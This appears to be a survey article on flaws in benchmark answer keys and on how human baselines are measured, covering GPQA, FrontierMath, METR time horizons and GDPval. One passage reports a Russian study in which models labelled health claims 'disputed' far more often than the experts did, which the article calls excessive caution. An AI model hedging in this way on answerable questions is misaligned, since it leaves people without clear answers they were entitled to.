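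### Looking at which models succeed

A question can also look suspicious when the models don't agree on an answer. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, use only a table of which models earned the mark on which questions. They assume that a model's total score reflects a single ability. It then follows that the probability of a correct answer is

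P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)),

where θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. A better model is more likely to succeed on every question, so success on one question should go together with success on the others. If strong models tend to fail a question that weak models pass, something may be wrong with it.

One such question comes from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. To test whether models produce harmful stereotypes, it asks for a story about a scheming "bird" (slang for a woman) who is a technology entrepreneur. Models that misunderstood the word and wrote about actual birds scored better.

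Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other questions, and reviewers examined the 50 most suspicious in each. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical questions, and a native speaker reviewed an exam in Thai. In the best case, 84% of the flagged questions had a real flaw. In GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed. Some of the faults were in the grading software, which accepted $7 as an answer but rejected $7.00.

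Truong and colleagues recommend using this approach with 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because a faulty question can go undetected if the models are too similar. The approach can also flag a sound question that tests an unusual skill. If every model fails a question, there is no pattern to correlate, so checking for questions where all the models disagree with the key can catch errors that the correlations miss.

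They also had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 questions of GSM8K before a person did. Of the questions it flagged as faulty, 98% were. This is weak evidence that it can find wrong reference answers, because about 28 of the roughly 30 faulty questions had grading problems and only one had a wrong reference answer.

### Questions that every model fails

In Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison, 107 of the 3,076 medical questions were missed by all twelve models. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same answer. Nananukul and Kejriwal then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the reference answers to the hardest questions. It judged the reference answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 (61%) of the 107 questions that every model had missed, but for only 60 (13%) of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed.

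Removing all 125 of these questions did not change the ranking of the twelve models. Every model failed 65 of them, which lowered all the scores equally, so removing those 65 could not have changed the ranking. The other 60 make up 2% of the test.

No clinician ruled on the disputed reference answers, so the true number of key errors could be quite different. Opus 5.5 may share mistakes with the other models, which Nananukul and Kejriwal warn can happen when models are trained on overlapping web data. Some of the disputes are also over borderline cases. In PubMedQA, one of the four benchmarks, models answer yes, no or maybe to questions about published studies. All twelve models answered "yes" when asked whether counting ovarian follicles predicts the outcome of IVF better than age and a hormone level, but the key has "maybe".

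Image questions provide better evidence that a question every model fails is a sign of a faulty answer key. In VQA v2, ten people answered each question about a picture, so the key can be checked against their answers without using models. Guo found that at most three of the ten had given the official answer on 13% of all questions, but on 53% of the questions that every model failed. On one of these, the models answered "tourist" and were marked wrong because the official answer was "london traveler".

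Models can also fail on the same question because they all lack the information needed to answer it. Some of the hardest questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) depended on a legal text missing from the prompt or a court ruling newer than the models' training data.

### Does the corrected key favour the models?

A common objection is that using models to correct a key is circular, since the key may come to reflect the models' own tendencies. The risk is clear when models also write the corrections. Kim and colleagues replaced the key with one model's answers and found that less accurate models scored too high because they got credit for sharing the reference model's mistakes. Models from the same company as the reference model sometimes gained a great deal. More accurate models scored too low because they lost marks wherever they were right and the reference model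 was wrong.

In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), three models screened another model's failures on questions about images to remove those caused by wrong labels. The three models answered each question without seeing the label. In a sample of 100 audited failures, the screening removed 36 of the 37 with wrong labels. But it also removed 15 of the 45 genuine model errors, 12 of them because the three models disagreed with a correct label.

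Models can share a bias toward one label as well as a factual mistake. Naked Science's *Ученые из России обнаружили систематические ошибки ИИ при проверке медицинской информации* describes a Russian study in which ten models classified 108 health claims as true, false or disputed. The three strongest models agreed on 90 claims, and 31% of those shared verdicts contradicted the medical experts. The models chose "disputed" almost 60% of the time, although only 26% of the claims had that label. When they chose true or false, they were usually right. An answer key revised to match the models would reward this excessive caution.

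The usual reply is that models only select the questions, and experts decide the answers. Yue and Vance's reviewers rejected the models' shared answer in two of the 63 settled cases. Expert review works best as a safeguard when experts form their own view before seeing the models' answers, as the engineers in OpenAI's audit did.

However, even perfect experts can't remove the bias that comes from using models to choose which questions the experts review. Suppose a key has 50 errors, and the models used for checking contradict 45 of them and reproduce the other five. The experts correct the 45 but don't review the other five. The checking models each get five marks for wrong answers, and a better model that answers those questions correctly loses five marks.

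*The Shared Word* (2026), a benchmark of Dutch word puzzles, initially looked for valid alternatives among the answers marked wrong for only a few models, which was unfair to the others. Checking all 18,866 different answers marked wrong was not feasible, so the paper reviewed every one that occurred at least six times and rescored all the models. This is fairer, but a valid answer that only one model gives can still count as wrong.

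The reply is weakest when experts can't decide. Yue and Vance left six of their 69 disputes unresolved, and Zhai and colleagues left 28% of *Humanity's Last Exam* uncertain. An evaluator can then keep the old answer, which may preserve an error; drop the question, which may remove some of the hardest material; or accept the models' answer, which makes the correction circular again. An expert who can't solve the problem may still be able to follow a model's solution, but would have to notice any small mistake in it. FrontierMath's early reviewers apparently often missed small mistakes.

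### Errors that the models share with the key

If the models give the same wrong answer as the key, they appear correct and nobody checks the question. This can happen when the question's author and the models learned from the same faulty source. If somebody had written an exam question from the original text of the plastics regulation, the key and all five models would have given the same wrong answer.

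Models can also repeat a key's errors because they saw the key in training. Land (2026) found in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that benchmark builders often copy questions from older datasets without correcting the errors, which gives models more chances to learn them. Land also uses the errors to look for models that may have trained on a benchmark, since such models match its wrong reference answers unusually often.

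Land's audit flagged questions with unusual patterns of success, much as Truong and colleagues do. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. But most questions are never flagged, so 3% of them can still be a large number. At those rates, flagging 500 questions in a benchmark of 10,000 would catch 405 faulty questions and miss another 285.

A few missed errors can decide a close comparison. One general practitioner wrote all the reference answers for *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark about current Australian clinical policy. The analysis found one wrong reference answer, and correcting it helped the models. Two wrong reference answers among the questions that the leading model got right would be enough to change the benchmark's conclusion. An expert could find such errors only by rechecking answers where the leading model matches the key.

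## How is human performance on a benchmark measured?

Human scores on a benchmark depend heavily on who takes the test. On MMLU, online crowd workers scored 34.5%, while the MMLU paper estimates that experts would score 89.8%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a computer science PhD student scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected these figures to place people and models on one scale of ability. When the lab included common-sense tests, average people ranked above experts. The average people had mostly taken these tests, which are easy for humans but were hard for models for a long time, while the more skilled groups had mostly taken difficult science tests.

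Time, tools, pay and the method of combining individual results also affect the score.

### The FrontierMath competition

In 2025, Epoch AI held a competition at MIT for about forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts. They worked in eight teams of four or five, and each team had 4.5 hours for 23 FrontierMath problems. They could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150.

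Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning rather than breadth of knowledge, where it thought models were already far ahead. It therefore picked seven general problems that a strong undergraduate could attempt and 16 advanced ones in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, fields that suited the experts taking part. To encourage teams to try the advanced problems, it gave two points for each of those and one for each general problem. But the published percentages count every problem equally, so a team that tried to maximize its points may have solved fewer problems than it could have.

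The teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. Together they solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, solved 22%, which is less than one problem more than the average team and three problems fewer than all the teams together.

The human average is probably too low, because no team had experts in all four advanced fields, and the 35% is probably too high, because it counts up to eight human attempts at each problem but only one by the model. Epoch AI judged that the fair figure for these 23 problems was between 20% and 30%.

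A further adjustment is needed to estimate how people would do on the whole benchmark, which had a different mix of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Competition problems | Share of competition | Share of full benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tier 1 (undergraduate) | 4 | 17% | 20% |
| Tier 2 (graduate) | 3 | 13% | 40% |
| Tier 3 (research) | 16 | 70% | 40% |

Epoch AI reweighted the results by taking the success rate in each tier and averaging the three rates according to the last column. For example, suppose the teams between them solved all four Tier 1 problems, two of the three in Tier 2 and two of the 16 in Tier 3. That is eight of 23, or 35%, but the reweighted score is

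20% × 4/4 + 40% × 2/3 + 40% × 2/16 = 51.7%.

Epoch AI's own adjustment raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%.

The article's author doubted this adjustment because it also raised o4-mini's score to about 37%, when the model had scored 19% on the full benchmark. One possible reason is that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than others in the same tiers. If the adjustment inflated the human scores by the same factor, the human range of 30–52% would fall to about 15–27%, though people and the model may not have benefited equally. The adjustment also gives three Tier 2 problems 40% of the weight, so solving one more or one fewer of them changes the result by 13 points. Despite these doubts, the author settled on 30–50% as the most informative human baseline for FrontierMath.

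The time limit probably lowered the human scores. Each team had four or five people working in parallel for 4.5 hours, or 47 to 59 person-minutes per problem, while a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model needed only 5 to 20 minutes per problem, but a longer limit might not have helped it as much as it would have helped the teams.

The competition also took place before Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in 2026. If the competition problems had errors at the same rate as the whole collection (42%), about ten of them were flawed, and some correct answers from both the teams and the model may have been marked wrong.

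### Average, best and pooled scores

Whether a model appears to outperform people can depend on how an evaluator combines the human scores. For *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, nine people answered 40 questions. The worst scored 25%, the average was 45% and the best scored 67.5%. Of 29 models, 21 scored above the human average and seven scored above the best person, but with only 40 questions, none of those seven leads was statistically significant.

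The best score in a group is also partly luck, because an evaluator picks out the best person only after seeing the results. A larger group would probably have a higher best score even if its members were no more skilled on average.

A pooled score counts a question as solved if anyone in the group solves it, so it rises as the group grows. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* describes a study of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Crowd workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, but for 99% of the puzzles, at least one of the ten assigned workers succeeded. Ten people who each had a 37% chance of solving each puzzle would also reach 99% together if their successes were independent (1 − 0.63¹⁰). The 99% is therefore good evidence that people can solve nearly all the puzzles, but weak evidence of how well any one person would do.

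Some benchmarks use a pooled score as their main human baseline. *PhysElite* (2026), a set of olympiad-level physics problems, combined students' old training attempts with new ones by fifteen students, who had 45 minutes per problem and a calculator. It averaged the best scores on each problem and reported an accuracy of 48.5%, which may be well above what any individual student achieved.

In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether an AI agent can build other agents, two people attempted each task with a flexible four-hour limit. The agent did worse than the stronger of the two on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead when both people were included. The agent's score was an average of three successful builds, so failed builds did not lower it.

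Another method is to take a majority vote, which gives the group one answer per question. Shared mistakes weaken it, as they do with models, and it can't help when nobody knows the answer. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen practitioners predicted which of two versions of a web page had done better in a real experiment. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 24 of 50 questions. The paper attributes the vote's failure to shared errors. But a majority vote of fifteen people guessing independently would also be right about half the time, so these figures alone don't show that the experts' errors were shared.

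In *Soohak*, Son and colleagues used a format much like Epoch AI's. They gave five teams of five people 79 problems and a nominal 4.5 hours, paid each participant $340, and allowed any tools except AI. The best team solved 30 problems (38%), and the five teams together solved 50.6%. Several models beat the best team, but only Gemini 3 Pro, with 60.8%, beat the teams' combined score.

The best team attempted only 38 problems and solved 79% of them. Another team attempted 44 and solved 25. Teams had about 17 person-minutes per problem, so their scores partly measured speed and the choice of which problems to skip. People tended to avoid long questions full of notation, even when they were not especially hard.

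The limit also affected which people did best. A team of five researchers with PhDs scored below the two strongest undergraduate teams, whose members had trained for mathematics competitions. Son and colleagues think the format, not weaker ability, explains the researchers' lower score, since competition training teaches people to find short solutions quickly and a researcher's specialty covers few of the questions. If the organisers had published only the researchers' score, readers might have taken it for the best that people can do.

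More preparation can make a baseline stronger. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and design experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid each of them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two people attempted each task, with the same computing budget and time limit as the AI systems, and the best attempt became the baseline.

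### Several expert scores for GPQA

GPQA's builders had specialists and skilled people from other fields answer its questions, and OpenAI later recruited its own experts. The published scores are:

| Who answered | Questions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts in the question's field | GPQA as a whole | 65% |
| The same experts, discounting acknowledged mistakes | GPQA as a whole | 74% |
| Skilled non-experts with web access | GPQA as a whole | 34% |
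| GPQA's experts | Diamond subset | 81.2% |
| GPQA's non-experts | Diamond subset | 21.9% |
| Experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond subset | 69.7% |

The scores for GPQA as a whole appear in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), and the Diamond scores come from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection. The experts had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field. The non-experts were similarly qualified in other fields and spent over 30 minutes per question on average.

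The 74% leaves out clear mistakes that the experts acknowledged afterwards. This figure is useful for estimating how many questions have a sound answer, because when an expert reads the official explanation and recognises a mistake, that is evidence that the answer key is correct. It is less suitable for comparison with a model, unless the model can also read the explanation and withdraw its mistakes.

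The first two Diamond scores are hard to interpret because they come from the same people whose answers were used to select the Diamond questions. The rule was to include questions that both experts got right and most non-experts got wrong, which raises the experts' score and lowers the non-experts'. The non-experts scored 21.9%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, although they were highly educated and had access to the web. The experts would have scored 100% if the rule had no exceptions, so their 81.2% suggests that some questions qualified despite an expert's mistake.

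OpenAI's recruits had no part in choosing the questions, so their score of 69.7% avoids this bias. Specialists who rechecked all 198 Diamond questions for *FindTheFlaws* (2025) disagreed with the question writers on seven, so errors in the answer key could account for at most 3.5 points of the 11.5-point gap between the recruits and GPQA's own experts. How the questions were selected probably explains much of the rest, but the two groups may also have differed in skill, motivation or time.

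Whether a model has reached "expert level" depends on which of these figures is used. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced that its model o1 had surpassed human experts on GPQA Diamond. o1 scored 77.3%, above the 69.7% scored by the experts OpenAI recruited but below the 81.2% scored by GPQA's experts. OpenAI added that the result didn't mean o1 was more capable than someone with a PhD in every respect.

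Later users often quote a human score for the wrong set of questions. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives 65% as the expert score on Diamond, although that figure is for GPQA as a whole. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a widely available testing tool, also quotes 65%, although the tool runs the Diamond questions. A model that scores 68% on Diamond would appear to beat the experts if compared with that figure, but it would score lower than both expert groups that took the Diamond questions.

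### Nobody is an expert in every field

GPQA covers three sciences, and *Humanity's Last Exam* covers over a hundred subjects. A model can outscore every person who takes such a test without being better than the best-qualified person in any subject. The following numbers are invented:

| | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicist | 90% | 40% | 35% | 55% |
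| Chemist | 45% | 90% | 45% | 60% |
| Biologist | 30% | 45% | 90% | 55% |
| Model | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model scores at least 20 points higher than each person overall, but 10 points lower than the specialist in each field. If each person answered only the questions in their own field, the three would score 90% together. If an evaluator instead counted a question as solved when any of the three got it right, and their successes were independent, they would score about 96%. The extra six points come from questions that the specialist got wrong and an outsider got right. To gain those points in practice, the group would have to recognise that the outsider's answer was correct.

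Which comparison is useful depends on the decision. Someone who has questions from many fields and could otherwise ask only one person might do better with this model. A chemistry department already employs chemists, so it should compare the model with a chemist on chemistry questions.

OpenAI's results for o1 show how an overall average can hide such differences. The model scored 92.8% on the physics questions in Diamond, 69.2% on biology and 64.7% on chemistry. Its lead over OpenAI's recruits therefore depended heavily on physics. Without human scores for each subject, readers cannot tell whether the chemists among the recruits did better than o1 on chemistry.

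Evaluators can reduce the problem by giving people only questions from their own field. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of the outcomes of scientific experiments, matched participants to subfields by expertise. They answered each question once without help and once after reading the same kind of background information that the models received. This makes the comparison fairer, but every subfield needs its own qualified people. Even with only four areas of mathematics to cover, Epoch AI could not give each of its eight teams an expert in every area.

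### What critics found in published baselines

Claims that models had surpassed people were common before today's chatbots. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined several of them. On SuperGLUE, a collection of ten tests of English understanding, the best systems beat the human score on six. But the people had answered only a sample of the questions, so people and systems had mostly not answered the same ones.

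BoolQ, one of the SuperGLUE tests, consists of yes-or-no questions about passages. People scored 89% on a sample of 100 questions, and one of the leading systems scored 92.4% on the full test. With a sample of that size, chance could move the human score by about six points either way, so the system's 3.4-point lead is weak evidence that it was better than people.

The tests also differed in how they combined people's answers. Most used a majority vote, but one about word meanings averaged individual scores and reported 80%. Five people who are each right 80% of the time would reach 94% by majority vote if their errors were independent. The choice of method could therefore change the human score by more than many of the gaps between people and systems.

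Where pay was known, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. The lowest rate was for a reading test on which the systems did clearly better than people, and Declerck and colleagues suggest low pay as one possible reason for the gap. The answer keys also had errors. One BoolQ question asked whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer was yes, even though the accompanying passage described shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo. A careful reader would be marked wrong, while a system trained on similar questions might pick up the pattern behind the official answer.

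Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no good evidence for superhuman language understanding. They added that the same flawed comparisons couldn't show that people were still better. They recommended training and paying participants properly, describing who they were, and publishing each person's answers so that other researchers could recalculate the human score.

Two years later, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed human baselines in AI evaluations and found that many of these problems remained. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) lists the main faults from that review as samples that were small or chosen for convenience, different questions for people and models, and no estimate of statistical uncertainty. Wei and colleagues concluded that existing baselines were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to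 support firm comparisons between people and AI, and proposed a checklist for designing and reporting better ones.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to describe who took the test, how they were recruited, how the human test differed from the model's, and what the organisers did to get participants to perform well. It also asks developers without a human baseline to explain why and offer another point of comparison. Following the standard makes a weak baseline easier to recognise.

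Romero and colleagues propose using the world population as the reference instead of small groups of test-takers. If a share p of people could answer a question, its difficulty is −log_B(p). With B = 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer has difficulty 2, and one that one in 1,000 can answer has difficulty 3. Nobody can test everyone, so they give a language model the results and demographics of a known group and ask it to estimate how everyone else would do. They checked the method by using subgroups' results to predict those of whole test samples, and the best version had low errors. The worldwide estimates are harder to check because even large international school tests underrepresent much of the world.

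## What does a human comparison show once models score higher?

Suppose that on a science benchmark school leavers score 35%, graduates 50% and specialists 70%. A model that improves from 40% to 60% has overtaken the graduates and is approaching the specialists. Once it passes 70%, the human comparison gives the same result, "above specialists", whether the model scores 72%, 85% or 92%. An evaluator can still point out that the model makes about half as many errors at 92% as at 85%, but that compares the model with its predecessor, not with people.

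There may also be little room above the human score. Experts would score an estimated 89.8% on MMLU, and Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contain an error. If so, a perfect model would score only around 93.5%, about four points above the experts, and much of the gap between the experts and 100% would be due to the answer key.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), a survey of reasoning tests, notes that models quickly reach or pass human level on many benchmarks, and that it is generally unknown whether the main cause is better models or leaked test questions.

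### Can people certify a model that is better than they are?

In chess or Go, a program that beats the world champion is plainly better, and stronger programs can play each other. Labelling tasks have no such contest. Models are scored against people's labels, so even a model more accurate than those people is marked wrong whenever it correctly disagrees with them. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) gives a way to show that a model is more accurate than its annotators even if nobody knows the correct labels.

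Researchers can estimate an upper limit on annotators' accuracy from how often they agree with one another. If two annotators are each right with probability p and make errors independently, they are both right, and so agree, with probability p². They may also agree on a wrong label, so their rate of agreement is at least p². If they agree on 81% of the items, p is at most √0.81, or 90%. On a task with only two possible labels, two wrong labels always match, and p is 89.4%.

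The annotators' errors don't have to be independent. If they tend to be right on the same items, both are right more often than p², and the limit still holds. For K annotators who may differ in skill, Xu and colleagues prove that average accuracy is at most

U = √(sum of all pairwise agreement rates / K²),

where the sum counts each pair in both orders and includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. For three annotators who agree 81% of the time, U = √((3 + 6 × 0.81)/9), or 93.5%. An approximate version leaves out the self-comparisons and gives 90%. The two versions converge as the number of annotators grows.

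The model's ordinary benchmark score is its agreement with the combined human labels. This score is a minimum for the model's true accuracy if, on items people have mislabelled, the model is at least as likely to give the correct label as to repeat the wrong one. The model then gains no more marks by sharing people's mistakes than it loses by being right when they are wrong. If this minimum is higher than U, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

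Both figures come from a limited sample, so the method allows for sampling error. With N items, the probability that an agreement rate is too high by more than t is at most exp(−2Nt²). For an error of two percentage points, this bound is 0.03% with 10,000 items but 23% with 1,821.

Those are the sizes of two tests that Xu and colleagues examined. In SNLI, the larger one, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five people labelled each item, and their average accuracy was at most 90.4%, or at most 87.9% using an approximate limit. A model called SemBERT scored 91.9%. Based on the approximate limit, the confidence that it was better than the average annotator was 99.99%. On the smaller test, where the task is to decide whether a text is positive or negative, the best model scored 97.1% against an approximate limit of 93.9%, but the confidence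 was only 62%.

Both assumptions can fail. Suppose a test is half chemistry and half biology, and a chemist and a biologist each get only the half in their own field right. Each scores 50%, but they never agree, so the approximate limit on their accuracy would be zero. Annotators who specialise in different subjects can therefore look much less accurate than they are.

The assumption about the model is doubtful if the model learned from labels written by similar annotators, as is usual on tests like SNLI, because it may have learned their mistakes too. Xu and colleagues checked both assumptions on pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes, where the task was to name the most common colour or shape and the correct answer was known. Both held, but the models had trained on computer-generated examples, so they had little chance to learn the annotators' mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting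 some trusted labels to check the assumptions where possible, but it may not be possible on the hardest questions.

The method also needs several people to label each item, preferably more people than there are possible labels. But expert benchmarks often have one author's answer to each question and no fixed list of options. A successful certification shows only that a model is better than the average annotator, who in these tests was not a specialist.

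### Putting groups of people on the models' scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It builds on a method by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together, so that two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to this scale as if they were models. As average people had ranked above experts when common-sense tests were included, the lab removed eight of the 38 benchmarks for its main results:

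| Group or model | Estimated capability |
| --- | --- |
| Average people | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalists | 1.54 |
| Specialists | 2.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.54 |
| GPT-5 | 2.81 |
| Groups of specialists | 2.97 |
| Top performers | 4.53 |

This scale has several human levels instead of one, so a model that outscores the specialists can still be compared with people who score higher. The lab estimates that the leading models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and specialists in 2025, and that they will reach the top performers by October 2027.

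However, the upper levels rest on very little evidence. Most groups have two to four scores. The two for top performers are 90% by the best player of a geography game and 90% by the olympiad medallist on MATH. The two for groups of specialists are the 35% that all the teams together reached in Epoch AI's FrontierMath competition and the rate at which finance experts agreed with one another, which isn't a test score. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends on what two people happened to score.

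The scale also assumes that the same tasks are difficult for people and models. Someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about time or space, but a model may fail it. Removing the common-sense tests puts the human groups in the expected order, but it also leaves out much of what people do better than models. The lab plans to add more dimensions and cautions that a model at specialist level on these tests may not be able to replace specialists at work.

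Model scores are hard to interpret without human reference points. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives GPT-6 Astra an index score of 166 in September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, in different units from the table. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, there may be no definitive answer to what such a score measures, though it used to track METR's time horizon closely.

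### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR uses people to measure how hard a task is. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's results. The model's 50% time horizon is the human working time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. This scale has no human score to pass, and it can continue for as long as METR can find longer tasks.

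The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is one hour. Its 98% horizon is only about five minutes.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people with as little knowledge of the project as a new employee might have, so someone who already knows the code would be faster.

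Estimated task lengths also depend on how people's times are averaged. METR uses the geometric mean of successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. In a note on the method's limitations, one of its main authors at METR (2026) estimates that using ordinary averages would raise task lengths by about 25%. METR also ignores failed attempts, because people often gave up for irrelevant reasons. Counting those failures as evidence that a task takes longer would raise the estimates further.

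METR has timed very few people on the longest tasks. When it expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, 31 were estimated to take people at least eight hours, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and used estimates for the rest. METR noted in March that no task took longer than 30 hours.

The results are therefore least certain for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved so many of the long tasks that few remained to show where it would start to fail. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact figure literally, and Understanding AI reports that a colleague, David Rein, described the measurement as "extremely noisy". Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. By one approach, correcting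 for them would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

The choice of tasks also affects the trend. With the expanded collection, the estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed.

In May 2026, METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then collected longer tasks and published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra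 can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The human times for such tasks will probably stay uncertain. Timing two people on each of 50 forty-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours of skilled work if everyone succeeded. METR's new tasks also include some without a clear right answer. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and METR's staff judged that none of the new AI evaluations the models designed were useful.

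Witkin's *Against the METR graph* raises objections besides the noise, arguing that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample and that the tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledged from the start that software scores every task, that no task involves working with others, and that few have a penalty for mistakes.

METR's main defence is that the trend matters more than any single horizon. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same. The task lengths differ by a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would have little effect on the long-run trend. The defence is weaker for recent progress, because only the newest models can do the longest tasks. If METR's estimates for those tasks are systematically too high or too low, METR could misjudge how much progress has sped up.

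Data from real work suggest much shorter horizons than METR's benchmark does. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research assignments that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those taking four to eight, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam mentions an estimate that specialists may be up to ten times faster than the general programmers METR timed. Dividing by ten still leaves a factor of three or four, which may reflect the messiness of real assignments.

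Others think METR's method may understate what models can do, because people also fail on long tasks. If people completed only 30% of 16-hour tasks, a model that completed 50% would be performing much better than them. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares models with human success rates at each task length, and suggests models will match people at every length around 2026 or 2027. METR has given its human success rates little weight, because the people it timed had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

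### Comparing the work itself

Evaluators can also compare a model's work with a professional's. OpenAI did this in 2025 with GDPval, a set of tasks, such as preparing a legal brief or a financial spreadsheet, from 44 occupations. Graders from the same occupation saw the model's work and a professional's without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie. At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

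A model's win rate against people can keep rising after it draws level with them, but grader error limits how high it can go. OpenAI found that two human graders agreed 71% of the time. As a rough estimate, if there are no ties, one piece of work is always truly better, and graders err independently, then 71% agreement means that each grader is right about 82% of the time. Even a model that always did better work would then win only about 82% of the comparisons. The real maximum could be higher, since graders probably agree more often when one piece of work is clearly better.

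By May 2026, GDPval was close to saturated. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, said this shows that models can do self-contained tasks from a wide range of digital work. In GDPval, models get the necessary documents and have to produce a finished piece of work, whereas in most jobs people have to find out what is needed. Tom Adamczewski pointed out that OpenAI had presented GDPval as an early indicator of automation, but productivity statistics don't seem to reflect its results.

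The Remote Labor Index also uses human graders, and it was still far from saturated at that point. The graders judge whether the client would have accepted the model's work on paid jobs from the freelance platform Upwork. Many of these jobs involve images or other media, and the models' failures were often obvious. Such failures are easy for humans to grade, but Burnham expects finer judgements to be harder.

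OpenAI has since built a longer version of GDPval for internal use. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on this version. That gain does not show how either model compares with a professional.

HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, tested whether experts could still improve a model's work. It contains 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote rubrics. OpenAI asked physicians to write the best replies they could, in some cases starting from its models' replies. The physicians improved on replies from September 2024 models, but their versions of replies from April 2025 models scored no better than the originals.

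This comparison is more practical than asking whether a doctor or a model scores higher, because many doctors would use a model as an aid. But a language model marked the replies against the rubrics, which probably favours long, thorough replies, while a doctor might normally give a short one and ask a follow-up question. The result also shows only that the physicians' changes didn't raise the score, so the newer models' replies may still have contained errors.

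### Is saturation a problem?

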